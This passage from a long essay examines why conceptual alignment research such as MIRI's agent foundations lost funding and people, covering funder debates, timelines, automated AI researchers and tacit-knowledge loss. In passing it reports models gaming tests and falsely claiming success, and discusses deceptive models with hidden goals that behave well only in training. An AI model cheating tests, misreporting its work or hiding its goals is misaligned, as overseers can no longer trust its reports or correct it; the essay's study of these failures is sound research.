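Other funders accept theory on narrower terms. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, invited proposals until May 2026 for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced AI systems. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offered grants of up to $1 million, or $5 million and more in a higher tier, for one to three years. Individuals could apply. A theory of idealised agents would have to connect to systems companies are building now. The British-led Alignment Project, which Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes as a fund of over £15 million, does include theory.

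The Long-Term Future Fund has a rule that could help unusual work. Zhang and colleagues write that the fund leans towards funding a proposal when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral, because such proposals are more likely to produce rare large successes than those everyone mildly likes. The managers applied the rule to a proposal from a group that maintains websites for the AI safety field. Two managers doubted that the project met the fund's standard, but another, Oliver Habryka, argued that good infrastructure work often consists of "illegible and diffuse support". The proposal passed on a vote. The rule helps a theorist only if at least one manager understands the proposal well enough to get excited.

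The same fund has paid to make research easier to understand. It gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to work with outside writers on turning blog posts about steering language models into academic papers. The fund's managers hoped this would save senior researchers the work of meeting academic conventions. Two preprints followed. Theorists could use the same kind of help, though an outside writer would find a half-formed definition harder to present than an experiment.

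### The argument over legibility

Before Duncan Sabien described MIRI's successes and failures in the 2025 discussion, a potential donor had asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The donor accepted that MIRI might have to withhold dangerous work, but said it could still disclose the hours spent, the type of project and whether the project was continuing. The donor thought secrecy might suit a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

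Sabien replied that the list was missing less because of secrecy than because MIRI wanted to be free to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying each one. It wanted to try both legible and less legible things, and to avoid the trap of funding only "clearly legible short chains" from an action to its effect. He repeated a colleague's joke that the colleague had a salary because wages are for people who can prove the value of their work within an hour. He said donors who wanted to buy a specific product were right to give MIRI less.

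The donor wasn't satisfied. Other organisations, such as the research group Rethink Priorities, also change projects as opportunities arise but still make some effort to explain past work to donors. The donor asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what the record showed about the team's competence. Sabien named the projects but said he couldn't draw comparisons that would help an outsider judge future ones, since MIRI intended to try things it had never tried.

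The two were partly talking about different things, since Sabien objected to demands for proof before a project begins, while the donor mostly wanted an account of projects that had already ended. An organisation can report on finished projects without agreeing to prove the value of new ones in advance. Soares did some of this reporting in 2020, when he wrote publicly that MIRI's most promising private research had largely failed.

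Sabien also said that MIRI's projects succeed roughly as often as its staff predict. If MIRI published the forecasts in advance and the outcomes afterwards, this could be exactly the evidence the donor wanted, but it would take a long time to build up. A group that starts a project every three years, each with a 10% chance of success, has only a 41% chance of at least one success in fifteen years. Until it has a track record, donors would have to judge the group on how well it reasons about its failures.

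### Three reasons a funder says no

Funders may turn down theorists for reasons that look the same from outside. One may want visible results, another may doubt that the research would make AI safer even if it succeeded, and a third may have new priorities or less money. The easiest way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would change the funder's mind. A finished theorem might persuade the first funder. The second would need a better argument for the research, as the response to Fallenstein and Kumar's paper illustrates. Nothing the researchers do would persuade the third, so they would have to find another funder.

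Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision on MIRI was mostly of the second kind. It also complained that the work was hard to evaluate, and it gave MIRI more money once a trusted expert praised the work on logical induction, so visible results mattered too. But it remained sceptical afterwards, and kept funding MIRI through two years of private research.

MIRI's dependence on large donors was a separate weakness. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to supply roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records $6,243,750 from that foundation, a little over 40% of MIRI's predicted budget for the two years. The rest of the 2020 award was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, and other donors made up the difference. The Berkeley Existential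 Risk Initiative, a smaller funder, gave only $300,000 of the $600,000 MIRI had expected.

A dominant funder also affects what other funders do. Open Philanthropy published its 2016 assessment partly because it expected other donors to be interested. Suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of supporting a group. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 83%. If the other four copy the largest funder's decision, the chance is still 30%.

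The main funders have never been completely independent of one another. Open Philanthropy was a large donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, and later matched other donors' gifts to it at two to one. Zhang and colleagues say the fund has distanced itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023, to increase the diversity of perspectives and the independence of funders and grantees. Even so, Open Philanthropy supplied almost four fifths of the money McAleese traced to the three main funds in 2024.

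This concentration may matter more to individual theorists than it did to MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund turned down Demski's full application, but that doesn't show which reason was decisive. A private donor then paid for the same research, so at least one donor was willing to wait for results.

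## Did the work stop looking promising?

Some people left conceptual research, or declined to fund it, because they no longer expected it to help. They give four main reasons: the central problems are still open after more than a decade, theories of ideal agents explain little about trained neural networks, AGI may arrive before the work becomes useful, and AI systems may soon do such work better than people can. Someone who admires the research might still not do it for either of the last two reasons.

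### A decade of open problems

MIRI published its first agenda for agent foundations in 2014, and nobody has yet settled its questions about how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, when it can trust a successor it has built, or how to make it indifferent to whether people switch it off. One opponent of a pause in AI development blamed the slow progress on a lack of anything to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the critic wrote, alignment researchers had no system resembling a general intelligence, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. The critic also wrote that MIRI had since admitted complete failure. This overstates the record, because MIRI's 2020 admission covered only its private engineering programme, although its leaders later lost hope in agent foundations too.

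Theorists did finish some things in those years. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published an analysis of what they called embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on, as any real agent is. Earlier theories had mostly treated an agent like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, acts on it through a controller and can in principle keep the whole game in mind. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't model everything in it. Its choices are not separate from the rest of that world, so it is unclear what "if I had acted differently" means. It can also build successors or rewrite itself, and its parts may work towards different goals from the whole. Each of these difficulties leads to a family of open problems, and Demski's tiling research belongs to the one about successors.

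In 2021 Garrabrant followed this with finite factored sets, a theory of how to infer the order of events from statistics. Suppose lamp X is on 90% of the time, and lamp Y is in the opposite state to X 90% of the time, whether X is on or off. The standard approach, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, looks for variables that are independent of each other. X and Y are not, so with only these two lamps the approach can't determine which comes first.

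Garrabrant's theory also considers variables that people can define from the original ones, such as D, which records whether the lamps differ. Knowing the state of X tells an observer nothing about D. Knowing the state of Y tells them a lot, because the lamps differ half the time when Y is on and 99% of the time when it is off. The natural account therefore treats X and D as basic and works out Y from them. A variable's history is the smallest set of basic variables that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's:

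$$h(X)=\{X\}\ \subset\ h(Y)=\{X,D\}$$

So X comes before Y, assuming that the independence of X and D is not a coincidence.

The main users of this theory seem to be the people who developed it. Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and four others extended it in their paper on factored space models. Other ideas from conceptual research have spread further. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a 2018 paper by Garrabrant and David Manheim for the danger that a model improves its scores without becoming safer. It also cites a 2019 essay by Evan Hubinger for the idea that a misaligned model might interfere with its own training. So researchers outside the theoretical groups have taken up their concepts and warnings far more than their theorems.

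The open problems count less against the research if little effort has gone into them. If MIRI had 10 full-time researchers on agent foundations, as Stephen McAleese estimated, then ten years of work came to about 100 person-years. The whole technical safety field, with about 600 people in 2025, does that much work in two months. Some problems also take a long time to solve. Logical induction, for example, answered a question that had been open for more than sixty years.

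Defenders of slow research also point out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. These examples are weak support, because people remember them for having succeeded. A more serious criticism comes from Conor Leahy, who co-founded the London company Conjecture and argues that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Mathematics provides some checks, as when researchers find that two requirements for a good reasoner conflict. But a proof can't show that the definitions fit the systems people will build.

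### Ideal agents and trained networks

The agents in MIRI's theories have goals, beliefs and a way of choosing, none of which engineers put directly into a neural network. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* extends the objection to theory about neural networks, specifically the programme of Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. It argues that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often through crude hacks and intuition, and predicts that progress in aligning these systems will come in the same way.

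History supports the first half of this argument, but alignment differs from the work that made AI more capable. Developers who want a more capable model train it, run a benchmark, change something and try again. Bowkis and colleagues explain that alignment researchers can't do the same, because they would need to know whether a powerful system causes harm when people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by trying. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Trial and error works less well when researchers can't see their mistakes in time. This doesn't make agent foundations the right alternative, and Bowkis and colleagues call for research on supervising AI systems and predicting how their training will generalise.

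Some theorists have answered the objection by testing their ideas on networks. In 2024 Adam Shai, a co-founder of Simplex, and his colleagues trained a small language model on sequences from a simple random process with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a process would track the probability of each hidden state, and in theory these probabilities, plotted as points, form an intricate fractal. The team found that pattern in the network's internal activity. The theory of ideal prediction had correctly described a structure that nobody designed into the network. But the network was small, and the theory is about prediction, while the alignment problem is mostly about goals.

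Elliott Thornley and his co-authors came closer to shaping goals when they trained simple agents to have the incomplete preferences his theory recommends. Nobody seems to have done the same with a large model.

John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme makes a prediction about AI systems, so evidence from existing models could count for or against it. One commenter cited an experiment in which different networks represented data in similar ways, even when it was unlike their training data. Another replied that people were confusing three claims: that the mathematics of shared concepts is correct, that the physical world divides naturally into such concepts, and that a particular AI uses them consistently enough for people to find its goals and redirect them. The first two could be true without the third. This commenter thought the third was very unlikely, and the plan for making AI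 safe depends on it.

Conceptual work can also help experimenters even when it doesn't predict a measurement. In 2019 Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, argued that training could produce a system with goals of its own that behaves well only during training. Experimenters now deliberately create models with faults like this to study them. The 2019 argument needed no theory of ideal agents, so its usefulness is better evidence for conceptual research in general than for agent foundations.

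### Did researchers choose the easier problems?

If most researchers prefer experiments, that may be because experiments are more promising. Wentworth rejected this inference in *The Field of AI Alignment*, using a story in which Alice gives up on a hard problem and Bob continues with an easy one. He compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He had hoped that the field would settle on a shared approach and then progress quickly, but he now considered that hope "basically dead".

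Wentworth's special case concerns AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other holds views that might permit racing. The company adopts a distorted version of the second thinker's approach, and its money and prestige then go to research that fits that version.

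Selection favours easy problems whether or not they are important, so Bob's career would look the same even if debate between AI systems were the key to alignment. This makes the popularity of experiments poor evidence of their value, which weakens the case against theory but gives no reason to think that theory is better. Wentworth acknowledges that he assumes theory is better, and he refers readers to earlier posts for the arguments.

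Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher, was sympathetic to the complaint but thought the conclusion went too far. He compared Wentworth to the language and vision researchers who once insisted that neural networks were only matching patterns and had made no progress towards real understanding. They were right about many of the flaws, but the networks turned out to be a large step forward. Gao added that most work in any field is bad, but a few people do good work.

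Wentworth replied that he was worried about the most popular alignment work, which he considered bad. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI research in general, where people had long looked down on making models larger because it wasn't novel, and many academics had disliked GPT-2.

Besides interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, Gao named four research areas he thought promising: building models with deliberate faults, studying why networks generalise, making reward signals hard to exploit, and finding ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Wentworth thought all four were basically useless for aligning a system much smarter than people. But he said interpretability might be on course to solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seemed to have. He also made an exception for singular learning theory,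 Timaeus's subject.

So the two disagreed much less about interpretability than about the other experiments. They disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will still work on systems far more capable than their supervisors. Gao's comparison can't settle that, because sceptics of neural networks could watch the networks improve, but nobody can yet see whether an alignment method works on a superintelligent system.

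Another participant shared Wentworth's worries but blamed people like him for part of the problem. The participant wrote that critics from agent foundations keep saying experimenters ignore the hard part, often apparently without reading the research, and that experimenters are often willing to change direction when they hear a specific reason why their project might not help. On this account, theorists lost influence partly because of how they argued.

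### Is there enough time?

MIRI's leaders publicly said they ended the agent foundations team because time was short. By that reasoning, a theory is worthless unless people can finish it before AGI arrives. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) disputed this in the LessWrong post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that AI systems may take over much alignment research before AGI becomes dangerous, and that an unfinished theory could direct their work. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter. Vladimir_Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since other safety research is more likely to be useful soon.

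In 2014, for instance, Garrabrant had only a failed proposal for a theory of logical uncertainty and a test that a correct theory should pass. A capable assistant with his notes would still have had a much better start than one with only the general question.

Several readers of the post raised objections:

- Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI researchers will pursue a direction only if company leaders, or AI systems the leaders trust, choose it. Theorists should therefore concentrate on credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help.
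- Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines reduce the usefulness of this work by a factor of about ten. He also warned that flawed theories could mislead the AI systems that inherit them, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe the argument.
- Another commenter pointed out that the plan relies on AI systems that are capable enough to do the research and still safe enough to trust with it.

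Wentworth replied to Jurkovic that theorists could use publicly available models themselves, so they would mainly need skill in directing them. Others doubted that access would last. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to spend their computing power on their own research, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might restrict their best models once those became too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

As a rough calculation from Charbel-Raphaël's estimate, suppose a year of theory is worth 10 units if AGI is far off and 1 unit if it is near, while a year of experiments is worth 3 units either way. Theory is then the better choice unless the chance that AGI is near is above 78%. If experiments are worth 6 units when AGI is near, the threshold drops to 58%. The units are invented, but the calculation shows that even a tenfold loss of value under short timelines rules out theory only for someone who is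 also fairly confident that AGI is near.

Few people have good reason to be very confident about that, and even MIRI's researchers gave widely different answers when it polled them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, says that people should weigh how likely each scenario is together with how much their effort would achieve in it. People sometimes plan only for the scenario they find most likely, which ignores whatever value theory would have in the others. One commenter on the LessWrong post added that superintelligence could still take a long time to arrive after the first human-level systems, and that aligning those systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of aligning superintelligence.

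### Should theorists wait for better AI?

*You should delay engineering-heavy research* advises against starting a big AI safety project without a clear reason to do it now. It draws an analogy with space travel, where a probe that leaves for the star Alpha Centauri in 2025 will probably arrive after one that leaves in 2040 with better engines.

In a simple model, the faster AI becomes at research, the less time a theorist saves by starting early. Suppose a project needs $W$ years of human work, and in $t$ years AI systems will be able to do the work $s$ times as fast. A theorist who waits finishes after $t+W/s$ years. One who starts now and hands over the unfinished part finishes after $t+(W-t)/s$ years, which is $t/s$ years earlier. For a four-year project with AI help arriving in two years, starting now saves two years if AI is no faster than people, about five months if it is five times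 as fast, and about ten weeks if it is ten times as fast. In the last case, two years of human work are worth a tenth of what they would otherwise be, which matches Charbel-Raphaël's factor.

The case for waiting depends mainly on how much AI will speed up the work. It is strongest for projects that are mostly programming, which is why Jurkovic also suggested postponing engineering-heavy work. Theory involves little engineering, so it gains less from faster coding than the experimental research that replaced it.

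The best recent evidence on AI systems as alignment researchers comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They did the work at Anthropic and its fellows programme. They gave agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct in small language models, such as deception and flattery of users. Five agents at a time worked on one fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

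$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall.

The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted one, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the people closed 20%. Starting from human ideas made no difference to the agents' results.

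The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, while the people submitted one idea and never saw how it did. Each winning agent score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, includes details more relevant to theory. The agents mostly followed the published literature. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. In a single test run without the literature review, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. If agents depend this much on existing literature, they have less to work with in a field that has little of it, as Vladimir_Nesov argued.

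The agents could also be original when asked. In two extra runs, they could pursue only ideas that an AI judge rated as novel, and their winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human proposals. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery. The team could tell which unusual idea had worked because it had a test for each fault. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve against.

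An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), also had a clear score. It is about supervising models that are smarter than people. In its experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

### Questions without an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether the answer is right, as with proving a mathematical result, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria, as with deciding what a research paper implies. People's judgement of fuzzy questions can be wrong in consistent ways. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists accepted for decades that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds.

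AI errors on fuzzy tasks may be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards outputs that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones the judges miss. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people. Some failures are easy to see for now. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Other AI systems have produced convincing but false mathematical proofs.

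AI should help agent foundations most with its mathematics. AI systems now write proofs of research-level results, and if a proof is in a formal language, software can check every step. But conceptual researchers also have to choose the definitions, and a proof checker can't determine whether a definition of trust or agency is right.

In the work on logical induction, Garrabrant spent more than two years looking for the right condition, but the core proof took only a day. An AI that only proved theorems would have shortened the months of writing up that followed. It might also have saved some of the earlier time by finding flaws faster, such as the one that made Garrabrant and Demski abandon their first proposal, but it would not have told them which problem to try next.

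*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) proposes automating alignment research in stages. People would first automate the research they can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, then use a very large amount of it to help automate the rest. The essay uses "conceptual alignment research" only for the rest, which is narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes work that a proof can settle. Under this division, much of agent foundations would be ready for automation early, and choosing its definitions would come last.

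One weakness of the plan, which its author accepts, is that research that makes AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because its results are easier to measure. In a reply to a reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the author wrote that restraint in developing more capable AI is therefore extremely important, even if the automation of alignment succeeds. If capabilities speed up first, there is less time for the last stage. Theorists who wait for AI to handle the definitions may get that help late, and it would be with the part of their work where they could least easily check it.

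### Which research did people lose confidence in?

Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in more than their own programme. They doubt that people at their present level of intelligence should attempt alignment at all, which counts against experiments as much as theory. Open Philanthropy's doubts in 2016 were narrower. It questioned the value of MIRI's agenda compared with other safety research, and hardly judged conceptual work elsewhere. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses doubt about theoretical work in general, at least as a way to align neural networks.

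Some readers thought MIRI's judgement applied to the whole approach. One argued online that MIRI had money to spare and had been the first to fund safety research, so its refusal to continue should count in any discussion of neglected approaches. Another replied that they agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the research MIRI used to fund was unlikely to yield much, but were optimistic about natural abstractions, singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Simplex's work and incomplete preferences. This commenter thought Soares and Yudkowsky had never considered most of these.

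A researcher whom MIRI had once supported gave a similar account of the damage. The researcher considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, but blamed MIRI for being an echo chamber, paying too little attention to earlier research and organising itself badly. By this account, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also encouraged people to think that if it was right, nothing would help, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else.

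## What knowledge is lost when a research group breaks up?

MIRI's old team has scattered, so if a funder regained confidence in agent foundations, a new group would have to start from what the old team's members wrote and what they could still teach. This would be harder the more of their knowledge was tacit, meaning know-how that people pass on by working together and that their writings do not fully contain. Most of the evidence on tacit knowledge comes from laboratory science.

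### Lasers built from written instructions

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had first operated in 1968 and announced in 1970. Earlier gas lasers worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the electric current tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The Canadians avoided this by using very short pulses. Their laser cost only about £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

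In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. In four of the twelve links Collins traced, someone moved to another laboratory for a long time. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls.

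*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives an example of what the articles about the laser left out. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

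The experts didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

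Some of the missing knowledge could have been put into words, but people held it back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have succeeded, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw one another as competitors, so they let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered little. The group that struggled with the electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

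Collins studied experimenters because their know-how is easier to observe, but he argued that all knowledge, however pure, is partly tacit. A teacher can explain the rules for solving an equation in a week, but pupils must also know when two *x*'s mean the same thing, which they have learned over years without anyone listing the rules. He admitted that he didn't know how to study tacit knowledge directly in theorists.

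A reader can check a published proof without visiting its author, so a new group could learn logical induction from the paper. The group would be less likely to learn from papers how to find the next result of that kind.

### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

If know-how exists only in people, it can disappear when they retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the atomic bomb would in an important sense be uninvented. The physics would still be in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of the know-how for building one.

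Building the first atomic bomb took a lot of knowledge that the written physics left out. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because he thought the bomb would be easy to design once there was enough plutonium. According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

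Even a detailed description of the atomic bomb didn't save much time. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a full account of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists tried to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original. Some of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium after a devastating war, rather than from a lack of know-how.

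A later episode is closer to the situation of theorists. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and designers relied more on computer calculations. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust these calculations too much, especially the younger ones once experienced colleagues had left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons. Conceptual alignment research has no such test, so a new group that took over a formal model without its authors' doubts might go on trusting it for much longer.

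MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to overstate their argument. A crude weapon might need much less skill than a sophisticated one. People would also know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage them and help them focus their efforts. And they could learn some of the skills elsewhere, for example in the nuclear power industry.

The last two reasons apply only partly to agent foundations. Universities teach logic, probability theory and decision theory, so newcomers can learn much of the technique there. Logical induction showed that one of the field's problems could be solved, but nobody knows whether the off-switch problem has a solution that would work for a powerful AI. The break in the work has also been short so far. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined a break of about two generations, while MIRI's team separated in 2024 and its best-known members are still doing research.

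### The measured cost of losing a colleague

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) follows the coauthors of 112 leading academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8% on average, and the decline was lasting. Studying sudden deaths avoids a problem with comparing people before and after other separations, which can mislead because colleagues often part when a project is already going badly.

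MIT News reported a slightly wider range of 5% to 10%, and said the fall was sharper for collaborators whose subjects overlapped more with the dead scientist's. This suggests that they had lost a source of ideas and criticism, and not just a famous name on their papers. Researchers later measured the distance between coauthors' subjects and found a more complicated pattern. Both close and distant coauthors published noticeably fewer papers, while those in between were fairly resilient. The quality of their work fell mainly among close coauthors, and it stayed lower.

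When a group breaks up, each member loses several colleagues at once. If losing one colleague reduces a researcher's output by 5% and these losses compound, someone who loses all nine colleagues from a team of ten would keep 0.95⁹, or 63%, of their former output. At 8% per colleague, they would keep 47%.

This comparison with the life sciences is too pessimistic because it treats every colleague as a star and assumes that none of them can still be reached. Former members of MIRI can still write to each other, and Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have published together. But the comparison may also be too optimistic, because a life scientist who loses one eminent coauthor usually has others to turn to, while agent foundations has so few researchers that a theorist may find no replacement.

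### What is tacit in conceptual alignment research?

Much of what an experienced theorist knows is which ideas have already failed. A forum post records the theory of logical uncertainty that Garrabrant and Abram Demski tried first and abandoned, but a newcomer has to know the post exists. Ough relates that a researcher at FHI was once briefly overjoyed because he wrongly believed he had solved AI safety. People who have seen many such solutions fail can save a newcomer months.

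Theorists also know why a result matters, and the reason may not be in the paper. Open Philanthropy's reviewers saw little in the two papers that led to logical induction, but Nate Soares found it interesting that their methods did not combine. A group that inherited only the papers could easily miss this incompatibility, which was the most useful thing about them.

Judging which questions are worth years of work is probably the hardest skill to write down. MIRI found it hard to speed up its agent foundations work, partly because new staff had to share the founders' research taste. Similarly, a former FHI colleague of Bostrom's told Ough that his ability became obvious only to people who watched him in discussion. According to Sandberg, an FHI study group discussed Bostrom's drafts of *Superintelligence*, and several separate papers grew out of those meetings.

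This kind of judgement can also be wrong. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had as much experience with MIRI's research as anyone, and they lost hope in it. A new group would need to know why, but MIRI has published only a short explanation.

### What MIRI and FHI left in writing

Agent foundations is better documented than most small research programmes. MIRI's team left papers with full proofs, an agenda of open problems, a long explanation of embedded agency, and Garrabrant's account of how he reached logical induction, including the wrong turns. MIRI's leaders also published debates in 2021. A patient reader could reconstruct a good deal from this material.

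The written record on tiling is less complete because some of Demski's 2024 work is unpublished. If he stopped working on it, a newcomer could read the theorems but would have few people to ask about the failed approaches.

The largest gap is in the record of MIRI's private engineering programme, which left almost no public results. Even Soares could not say why it had failed. Another team could spend years on the same approach without learning that MIRI had tried it, or how. Losing the record of a failure is worse than losing a successful method, because a team that rediscovers the method at least ends up with something that works.

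FHI published a great deal. Ough reports a former research scholar's list of concepts that its staff helped develop. The list includes information hazards, which are true information that can do harm when it spreads. It also includes the unilateralist's curse, the idea that if several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it even when it is a mistake. Such ideas are easy to learn from an article, and people who never visited FHI use them.

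The conversations behind FHI's articles are mostly gone. Its old office had a central room surrounded by whiteboards, which Sandberg calls the institute's "shared brains", but the office it moved to in 2021 did not have them. Outsiders preserved some of the written record. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, and a short closing statement replaced the site in 2024. Sandberg cites the institute's early newsletters and stated goals from copies in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages.

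### Does a break-up spread knowledge?

A third of the links Collins traced in his study of lasers involved someone moving to another laboratory, so people who leave a group can also take its skills to places that lack them. FHI worked partly on this principle. Sandberg describes how it would take up a neglected subject, attract researchers to it and let it go once others could continue.

Several organisations grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), including the Centre for the Governance of AI and AI Impacts, which began as a project by Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others. Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped to start in 2006, led to LessWrong, the forum where alignment theorists now publish many of their results. Former FHI staff work in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

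Fewer of FHI's former researchers continued with conceptual alignment. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the off-switch problem, co-founded a company that is trying to develop fundamentally safe AI, where he is chief mathematician. Toby Ord and Eric Drexler work on AI governance, and Anders Sandberg joined a new centre that studies the long-term future. Sandberg thinks FHI was very successful at producing successors, but that many of them have different goals or do not resemble it.

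His report quotes a member of FHI who doubted that anyone could rebuild the institute by copying its structure, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. The member compared such an attempt to a cargo cult, a term for Pacific islanders who are said to have built imitation airstrips after the Second World War in the hope that supply planes would return. But the member also thought FHI could be partly replicated, since it had proved that such an institute was possible and its culture had spread through wider networks. On this view, a new institute would need to recruit people who already share that culture before deciding on its rules.

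How much knowledge is lost depends heavily on where people go. The laser builders joined laboratories that wanted to build lasers, and FHI's governance researchers left together and kept working as a team. MIRI's agent foundations researchers had no such laboratory to join, and they now compete for money from the same few funders. In Collins's study, similar competition made the universities reluctant to help one another, and one was refused a grant because its project was too similar to another's. Alignment theorists may be less secretive, since they often post unfinished ideas on public forums.

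Breaking up a group can also free people from its assumptions. Inside Higher Ed explains the Planck principle as the idea that science advances much more through generational change than through individual scientists changing their minds. Some critics of MIRI thought its circle was too small and its members too alike, so the group's breakup might make room for other approaches. The theory of concepts has advanced since 2024 with ideas from both Eisenstat and an outsider, John Wentworth. But Wentworth's programme began before the team broke up, so the two lines of research might have come together anyway.

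### What can be saved

Researchers have several ways to keep know-how alive without a shared employer, and there is some evidence for each of them.

- **Records of failed attempts.** Students who understand an old mistake, such as the one in Armstrong's off-switch proposal, are less likely to repeat it, and AFFINE built its seminar on this idea. Such records may also help AI systems, since Anthropic's automated researchers did worse in their one test without the literature. Records rarely replace conversation, though. When an unusually detailed guide to the laser finally appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, the first thing an American laboratory did was to phone its authors.
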